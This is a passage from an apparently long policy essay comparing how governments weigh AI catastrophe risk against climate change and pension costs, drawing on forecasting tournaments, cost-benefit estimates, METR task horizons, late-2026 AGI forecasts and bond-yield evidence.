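Governments organise themselves around problems they already know. *Solving for X?* (2021) argues that strategies for governing AI have mostly focused on clear, pre-defined problems. For instance, a welfare department might study unemployment from AI while the interior ministry studies fraud, but nobody studies what would happen if both rose at once. A danger that fits no existing department, such as loss of control over AI, is the easiest to miss.

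Old departments can delay the response to any new problem. Climate change once had this difficulty, and to some extent still does. The book *Obstacles to Environmental Progress* has a chapter on mismatched or overlapping authority. Britain did not have a department with climate change in its name until 2008, twenty years after governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but it founded what is now the AI Security Institute only about a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

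Organised constituencies are a more plausible cause of unequal treatment. Pensioners see themselves as a group, vote in large numbers and notice at once when a government takes money from them. In 2024 the British government withdrew winter fuel payments from most pensioners, and after a year of protest it restored them to around nine million people. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe do not see themselves as a group. People with a specific complaint about AI can organise, as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they went on strike and won limits on its use in scripts. But those limits concern jobs and pay, and do little for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

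Pensioners mostly defend pension spending, which is different from planning for its future cost. A strong pensioner lobby can even worsen the long-term problem by making reform harder. Its influence explains why pensions take so much of the budget, but not why the Office for Budget Responsibility projects pension spending fifty years ahead.

Governments also treat technology as a source of growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the British government adopted in January 2025, is mostly about building computing capacity and encouraging businesses and public services to use AI. A finance minister who needs the extra tax revenue has a reason to focus on the benefits. Chalali describes a wider habit of treating growth as a condition for public action, and recommends making government budgets less dependent on fossil fuels. Governments promoted coal and oil for growth too, and the income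 from them still makes some governments slow to act on climate change. Treating AI as a source of growth draws planners' attention to productivity, which is how AI enters budget projections, and away from the ways AI could do harm.

### Is climate change the harder problem?

*Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2024) compares climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect how governments can deal with them. The comments in this table illustrate the attributes and are not Ojanen's assessments.

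| Attribute | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Well-understood physics, uncertain emissions | Little agreement on the most serious harms |
| Spatiality (where causes and harms occur) | Emissions and harms in every country | Few leading developers, possible harms anywhere |
| Temporality (when harms occur) | Mostly decades after the emissions | Within months or after decades |
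| Linearity | Warming roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide, with possible tipping points | Sudden changes possible |
| Path dependence | Power stations last for decades | Hard to withdraw a model once people can download it |
| Accountability | Billions of emitters, but good national figures | Few developers, but failures can be hard to trace |
| Capacity to address | Many proven technologies | No proven way to control systems far more capable than people |
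| Cost | Large investment now for benefits later | Cheap research, but possibly lost growth |

Ojanen concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term governance problem because it involves a clearer conflict between generations. People who cut emissions today make sacrifices that mostly benefit people born later. With AI, the people who make sacrifices for precautions may well be the ones who would suffer without them, so they have a selfish reason to act. Ojanen also finds that, in extreme cases, both problems could cause lock-in, through climate tipping points or advanced AI whose goals differ from its makers', and recommends precaution against both.

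This undermines the explanation that governments neglect long-term problems because future people can't vote. If that were the main cause, governments would neglect climate change more than AI, but they have spent decades building laws and institutions for climate change. Ojanen's conclusion is about conflict between generations, though, not about which problem is more dangerous. People may find it easier to care about a problem that will arrive within ten years, but that problem may also be harder to solve in time.

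### The case that planners judged correctly

Planners may have given AI less weight because they had less evidence for it. The Future of Humanity Institute's brief cites a 2012 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2050. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem*. A minister who read either forecast could reasonably have decided that pensions were more urgent.

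The brief also described many of the risks as too unknown, and some as too far off, for confident policies against specific outcomes, so it recommended research and adding the risks to official risk registers. Its estimate that preventing a technological catastrophe was worth at least $200 billion a year relied on the opinions of participants at a single conference in 2008.

Officials have since given AI more weight as the evidence has grown, which looks more like sound but delayed judgement than stubborn neglect. British officials wrote their first AI scenarios within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and their scenarios now include loss of control over AI. The Congressional Budget Office adjusted its baseline to account for AI in February 2026.

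Expected harm can still be large when the evidence is weak. Suppose a planner finds two estimates of the chance of a catastrophe equally believable, 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent. The planner should use their average, about 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the lower estimate. Weak evidence is a better reason to spend little if it means that nobody knows what would work, because that makes the problem less tractable. Research may still be worth funding in that case.

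### How to tell bias from judgement

Good forecasters make errors in both directions, so repeated errors in one direction suggest bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters underestimated AI's progress on two difficult tests. They did so again in the follow-up contest for 2023. But British statisticians also underestimated life expectancy for decades, and the International Energy Agency kept underestimating solar power. Official forecasters have stuck to wrong assumptions in many fields, which makes it harder to attribute the errors about AI to a bias specific to AI.

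Underestimating AI's progress is also different from underestimating its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on the risk of human extinction. If the people who best predicted AI's progress had also been the most worried, that would have been good evidence that planners worry too little.

Comparing AI with other dangers for which the evidence is equally weak could help explain any neglect of AI risks. Willis and colleagues put AI in the same group as extreme climate change and engineered pandemics. If governments spent much less on reducing AI risks than on the other two, even though the possible harm and the scope for reducing it were similar, that would suggest a bias against addressing AI risks in particular. If they neglected all three, a preference for measurable problems would be the more likely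 cause.

Researchers could test the effect of presentation more directly by giving officials the same evidence about AI in different forms. One group might see growth rates and another doubling times, or one might see numerical probabilities and another equivalent verbal descriptions. Each official would then divide a budget between AI, flood defence and pension reform. Any consistent difference between the groups' budgets would come from the way the evidence was presented.

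The research that governments fund also indicates how they judge a risk. A planner who thought the evidence was weak but the possible harm was large would pay for better evidence. Britain already does this by funding the AI Security Institute.

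## How do the likely harms compare?

Over the next fifty years, warming will probably cost Britain more in lost income than any information technology risk that economists have measured. The expected harm from AI could still be larger, because AI may be more likely to kill nearly everyone. The comparison depends mostly on how likely AI is to do so, and two groups of forecasters who debated that question for months gave final estimates that differed by a factor of eight.

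### Ordinary losses from warming

In July 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility estimated that if the world is on course to warm by just under 3°C by 2100, British national income in the early 2070s will be about 8 per cent lower than without climate change. If the economy would otherwise grow by 1.5 per cent a year, it would still be almost twice its present size by then.

Cutting emissions could not prevent all of this loss. In the OBR's cooler scenario, where warming peaks at about 1.7°C, national income is still 3.2 per cent lower in 2073-74. The difference between the two scenarios is about 4.6 per cent of national income, and which one occurs depends mainly on countries that emit far more than Britain.

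The 8 per cent figure has also lost much of its support. The damage model behind it comes from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors. NGFS (2025) reports that in December 2025 the journal *Nature* retracted the study on which the model relied. Critics had found faulty data for Uzbekistan and thought the study understated its uncertainty. Leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss of world output in 2100 under very high emissions from 62 to 23 per cent. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) reports that the researchers will submit a new version, and the NGFS plans to use a different method in its next scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

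The OBR's previous estimate, from 2024, was about 5 per cent. It came from an older model that ignored rainfall and swings in temperature, so it may be too low. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that the threat remains even if the true figure is disputed. Rising, Khurana and colleagues (2026) support this in *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*, which combines results from many models and expert judgements. According to LSE, they found that warming already costs Britain between 1 and 4 per cent of national income, and would cost between 2 and 20 per cent by 2100 if it reached 4°C. Catastrophic impacts, such as the destabilisation of polar ice, account for half of the expected damage.

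Warming could harm hotter countries more. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) collected estimates that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by between 9 and 27 per cent. The highest estimate assumes that warming slows growth permanently. The OBR's own figure leaves out rising seas, tipping points, and disruption to trade and migration. Adaptation could make the damage smaller than the models imply, but the OBR thinks its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

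National income also leaves out most of what is lost when someone dies. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat, or about 5 million in total. The economist Daniel Bressler calculated in 2021 that warming of about 4°C would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100, and that ending emissions by 2050 would prevent 74 million of them. Present policies point to less warming than 4°C. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, puts heat deaths at about 546,000 a year in the decade to 2021, but many of those deaths would have happened without warming, and milder winters save some lives.

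### Pensions and resources

Pensions mostly move money from taxpayers to pensioners, so a shortfall costs the country only the output lost because of higher taxes. If every extra £100 of tax reduces output by £25, the immediate tightening of 3.8 per cent of national income needed to stabilise British debt would cost about 1 per cent of national income a year. Waiting until the early 2050s would raise the required tightening to 8 per cent and the annual cost to 2 per cent.

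How the burden is shared still matters. Studies reviewed by the Office for Budget Responsibility suggest that around 40 per cent of working-age people will miss a standard target for retirement income, and around 10 per cent will fall below a minimum living standard. A government that delays action too long could also face a debt crisis. Greece's economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, a larger loss than most estimates of what warming will do to Britain's economy by the 2070s. But neither pension shortfalls nor the resource shortages that governments now plan for threaten human survival. American output fell by about 3 per cent in the recession that followed the 1973 oil embargo, and then recovered.

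### Harm from information technology so far

Research for the British government in 2025 put the cost of significant cyberattacks at £14.7 billion a year, or about 0.5 per cent of national income, which is half the lowest figure Rising and colleagues give for present climate damage. A single attack can be much worse than average. The one that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the economy about £1.9 billion. The OBR has estimated that an attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing by 1.1 per cent of national income, according to Newswav's *UK finances in vulnerable position after reversed spending cuts says OBR*. Climate damage would add a lasting 2 per cent a year to borrowing before interest by the early 2070s.

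On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download. The agency found nothing new in the methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is at least eight times the earlier rate, although many of the breaches may have been minor and not all involved AI.

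These attacks show that the harm can grow much faster than climate damage. If the cost of cyberattacks doubled every year from 0.5 per cent of national income, it would reach 8 per cent in four years. Nobody has shown that costs are rising that quickly, and the National Cyber Security Centre thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

### How likely is extinction?

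In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the AI figure is the product of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that it would then lead to catastrophe. These were one writer's judgements from before ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions and the strongest climate responses now looked less likely.

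The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, was a more systematic attempt. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists for four months, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters compared their reasoning with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists.
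3. The organisers put both kinds of people into mixed teams, which debated the questions.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and everyone made final forecasts.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts. The organisers paid for accuracy on short-term questions. They could not do the same for correct predictions of human extinction, so on long-term questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted what other skilled forecasters would answer. This encourages careful thought but can't show that the answers are right.

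| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The figures are medians, and extinction here includes cases with fewer than 5,000 survivors. Longterm Wiki reports that the two groups converged very little despite the debate. Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The main results did not include a separate estimate of extinction risk from climate change, so they cannot directly settle whether AI is the greater danger.

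The specialists predicted AI progress over the next three years better than the superforecasters did, as the previous section described, but they did worse on climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. People who devote their careers to a technology may expect more of it, and AI happened to be the field where that was correct. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups. Extending existing trends with a simple rule was more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

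AI researchers in surveys have given estimates similar to or higher than those of the tournament's specialists. The median answer in a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and the median was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15 per cent of the people they contacted replied, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. AI researchers also aren't necessarily good at predicting how AI will affect society.

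In a world of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI means about 30 million expected deaths, and the specialists' 3 per cent means 240 million. Bressler estimated 83 million deaths from about 4°C of warming. The expected deaths from AI are therefore about a third of Bressler's estimate on the superforecasters' figure and about three times it on the specialists'.

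### Extreme warming

That comparison leaves out the worst climate outcomes. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had studied warming of 3°C or more too little, given its likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates leave about a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the world by more than 5°C. Even moderate emissions could therefore cause extreme warming if the climate is unusually sensitive.

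Kemp and colleagues were concerned less about heat itself than about famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and how these might make one another worse. They did not claim that heat alone would kill everyone. They calculated that, on a high-emissions path, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Those places include parts of two countries with nuclear weapons. Recovering from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, might also be harder in a hotter world.

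Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists had already studied catastrophic warming a great deal, because so much research used the highest emissions pathway. Their point is fair for temperature but much less so for war and social collapse, which few climate models include.

Including the extreme outcomes of climate change can alter how it compares with AI. Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change would add at most 8 million expected deaths, far fewer than Bressler's 83 million. But a 5 per cent chance that famine and war kill a quarter of humanity would add 100 million, though nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Climate change could therefore have a very large expected death toll even if it has no real chance of causing extinction, whereas AI's expected toll comes almost entirely from extreme outcomes.

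### The $200 billion calculation

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute tried to estimate what it would be worth to be safe from new technologies. Its calculation had four steps:

1. The world economy produced about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, all future output is worth 70/0.03, or about $2,300 trillion today. The institute rounded this down to $2,000 trillion.
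2. A catastrophe destroys a tenth of that value, or $200 trillion.
3. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent over a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year.
4. The expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

A discount rate reduces the value of future money. At 3 per cent, $103 next year is worth the same as $100 today. The table also changes the other assumptions.

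| Chance over a century | Share of value lost | Discount rate | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth | 3% | $200 billion |
| 10% | A tenth | 5% | $140 billion |
| 0.1% | A tenth | 3% | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | Everything | 3% | $20 billion |

The probability matters most because estimates of it vary by the largest factor. The 10 per cent figure came from people at the 2008 conference, who were probably more worried than most. It also covered all new technologies, so AI would account for only part of the $200 billion. That total is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed 1 per cent of it would be worth $2 billion a year.

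The same method allows a rough comparison with warming. Suppose British national income doesn't grow, and climate damage rises steadily to 8 per cent over fifty years and then stays there. Suppose also the chance of extinction from AI is spread evenly over the next 75 years. The table gives the present value of each expected loss, in years of current national income.

| Risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|
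| Climate damage reaching 8% | 1.4 years |
| Climate damage reaching 5% | 0.9 years |
| 10% chance of extinction from AI | 1.3 years |
| 3% chance of extinction from AI | 0.4 years |
| 0.38% chance of extinction from AI | 0.05 years |

Measured by lost income alone, AI would need a more than about 11 per cent chance of causing extinction to do more expected harm than climate damage of 8 per cent. But people value their lives at more than the income they would lose by dying.

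### Does the case depend on distant generations?

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that if those lives count fully, a government should cut pensions and medical care for even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, which voters would never accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count at all.

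The method depends on the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group of people would pay to prevent, on average, one death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. That is roughly the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and its main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million.

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, plus a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 per cent chance over a century of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more. An average American then has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that these reduce the chance of catastrophe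 in that decade by 0.1 percentage points:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the measures save about 181,500 of 330 million lives on average.
- At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost if the reduction in risk is larger, at 0.5 percentage points, assuming the main value assigned to a life and a 3 per cent discount rate.

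Shulman and Thornley offer a judgement rather than evidence for how much the package would reduce risk, and this is the weak point. They also estimate that about $300 billion would go on preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures would pass the test even if they only helped against outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19, so the result for the whole package is weak evidence that the AI spending would pass on its own.

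However, the AI part can pass a cost-benefit test on its own. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 over the decade. The superforecasters' estimate implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction from AI per decade, so the money would have to remove about 3 per cent of that risk. On Ord's estimate, it would have to remove less than 0.2 per cent. This is good support for the absolute reading of the claim, that AI gets too little money, but much weaker support for the relative reading, since many climate policies would pass the same test.

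Valuing lives in this way also changes the comparison in years of income. The $11.8 million figure is about five times the present value of an average American's share of national income. If losing everyone is five times as bad as losing all future income, an AI extinction risk above about 2 per cent does more expected harm than climate damage of 8 per cent. The specialists' estimate is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it. Counting deaths from warming would raise the threshold.

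Counting foreign deaths for one risk but not for another could also bias the comparison. The Biden administration's estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide included harm to people in other countries. Comparing that estimate with only the American deaths from an AI catastrophe would leave out about 96 per cent of the people at risk from AI.

### Can anyone trust these probabilities?

Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the methods behind most of these estimates in *Democratising Risk*, while working at two of the main institutes that study extinction. Kemp later led the work on *Climate Endgame*. *Democratising Risk* argues that numbers such as Ord's make personal judgements look scientific, because nobody can check the numbers or easily tell how much they depend on the author's values. For instance, under Bostrom's early definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years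 without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp also think that asking which single hazard could kill everyone favours speculative dangers. Climate scientists have a great deal of data, which limits the scenarios they can propose, while it is hard to rule out any scenario about a machine that nobody has built. People who ask that question will therefore tend to choose AI. Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much each problem adds to the overall danger, including by weakening societies before something else goes wrong.

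Multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses can also produce implausible conclusions. Bostrom calculated that if there were a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future lives, a minuscule reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than saving a billion people. By the same logic, a person should give their wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough magical reward. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility.

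Shulman and Thornley avoid this last problem because they use probabilities of a few per cent, count no loss beyond the deaths of people now alive, and apply the same rules as for road safety. Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that the risk from AI is high enough to deserve attention, and answer that this reply works only if the estimates can be trusted. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that even the survey answers can depend on small changes in wording.

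Counting indirect effects, as Cremer and Kemp recommend, doesn't clearly justify giving climate change priority either. Warming might start a war, but AI might help someone design a pathogen or disable a power grid during one. Demanding good data before acting also skews spending towards harms that are easy to measure. Although climate economists have far more data than AI researchers, faulty figures from one country distorted a damage estimate that central banks and the OBR used.

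Even if a government refuses to estimate how much its spending would reduce the risk, its budget implies an estimate. If it accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis and turns down the $10 billion for AI, it is acting as though the money would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 65,000. Officials may find it easier to judge whether that is believable than to estimate the chance of extinction.

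## Which problem comes first, and does that make slower plans pointless?

If AI transforms society before 2050, it will do so before the worst of the warming and the peak in pension costs, and it may change both problems. Some people therefore want governments to deal with AI now and the slower problems later, perhaps with AI's help. A few think planning for the second half of the century is a waste of effort. Recent forecasts give some support to treating AI as urgent, but much less to dropping the slower plans, because many of those plans would still be useful after a transformation and some get more expensive if delayed.

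### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known evidence on timing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures them:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
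3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs.
4. The agent's time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes 50 per cent.

A time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

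By May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to reliably measure AI's ability to complete tasks that take a person more than 16 hours. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

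The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount doesn't always mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

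AI does worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

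The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. The chart-based estimate for September 2026 was that the best AI could finish 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Critics have suggested that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, which would make AI look worse than it is.

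If real-world performance improved as fast as METR's horizons, it would make up a gap of 133 times in only a little over two years, since that takes about seven doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the chart-based estimates between June and October. Four months is a short period, but if that difference persists, AI could take decades to do at work what the chart suggests it will do by 2030.

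### Forecasts from late 2026

Forecasters usually give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, but they define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the mental tasks most people can do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that in November 2026 he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65 per cent. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

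Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who had earlier reviewed the objections to explosive growth, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20 per cent that AI rapidly improves itself and surpasses every human expert before 2029.

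Legg and Hassabis work for a company that gains from excitement about AI, but people in their position have recently forecast better than most. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public expected far too little, AI experts expected somewhat too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same way gives a range of 2028 to 2035, though a rule based on short-term forecasts may not work for AGI.

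The table puts these dates beside the official projections for slower problems.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2028 | Minimal AGI (65% chance, according to Legg) |
| 2028 or 2029 | AGI, on Hassabis's forecast |
| By 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field, on Patel's forecast |
| Early 2030s | Warming reaches 1.5°C |
| 2034 | US Social Security's reserves run out |
| 2040 | Full automation, on Erdil's median forecast |
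| Late 2040s | British public debt is on a clearly unsustainable path |
| 2075-76 | The British state pension costs about 9% of national income |
| 2081–2100 | Warming reaches 2.7°C if past social and economic trends continue |

Even Erdil's median date comes before the worst effects of the slow problems. But Social Security's reserves run out six years before that date, and by then warming will probably have passed 1.5°C. Congress can't put off pension reform until AI has transformed the economy unless the forecasters who expect that sooner are right.

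### Why the effects may come later

A machine that can do a job doesn't change the economy until someone uses it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly. For instance, they point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

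The history of electricity supports the view that AI could take decades to transform the economy. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods. If AI spread at the same pace, AGI in 2029 might not transform the economy until around 2060. AI could spread faster, because companies can rent it over the internet and AI agents could do some of the reorganising themselves. Kapoor and colleagues also want researchers to find out which obstacles to adoption society could safely remove.

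Slow adoption would delay economic growth and job losses more than it would delay misuse, because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted it. The effect on loss of control would be somewhere in between, since an AI system can do more damage once businesses and governments have given it access to money and infrastructure. AI could therefore become dangerous years before it produces enough growth to make pensions affordable.

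### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so some economists look at market prices instead of asking for opinions. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. A simple version of the relationship is:

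*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *m*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer to have things sooner), and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1 per cent, *θ* at 1 and growth of 1.5 per cent, the interest rate is 2.5 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent a year would raise it to 31 per cent.

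Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to test the link between interest rates and growth. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests. The American data run from 1999 to 2022, which is too short for two separate 20-year periods. Chow and colleagues also found a similar link in survey forecasts from 89 countries.

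Share prices are harder to interpret. AI could raise company profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices further.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the idea in a January 2023 post. They noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. The real yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds was below zero in late 2021, about 1.5 per cent when the post appeared, and roughly 2.5 per cent in late 2025.

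That is far below 31 per cent, but investors who thought transformative AI fairly likely would demand much less than 31 per cent. Suppose there is a chance *p* that, before a 30-year bond repays its owner, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is worth about 1 − *p* times its value without that risk, so its annual yield is higher by roughly −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

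| Chance of extinction or enormous wealth within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

A real interest rate of 2.5 per cent is good evidence that bond investors don't think transformative AI is almost certain. But it does little to rule out that they see a one in four chance, which would raise the rate by only one percentage point.

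The rise since 2023 is about that large, but it has many other explanations. Central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation and began selling bonds. Governments have borrowed heavily, and technology companies are borrowing to build data centres. This borrowing can push up interest rates even if investors expect only ordinary growth.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the theory by distinguishing growth that gives people more of what they already buy from growth that lets them buy things that don't exist yet. Someone who expects a drug that stops ageing has a reason to save for it, which would push interest rates down. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because their savings will matter if they survive. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete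 to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and in that model interest rates still rise well before any breakthrough.

Bond prices can also reflect rules and habits rather than forecasts. For years, British pension funds bought long inflation-linked bonds to match the pensions they had promised. In 2021 the real yield on some of these bonds was below minus 2 per cent, though hardly anyone expected the economy to shrink for 30 years. Investors who do expect AI to cause a catastrophe also have little reason to bet on it, because they couldn't spend the winnings.

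### A hazard rate for plans

Vinge said in a talk that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical, because events after it would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". A planner who took this literally might still plan for the years before the singularity, but would give no weight to benefits after it.

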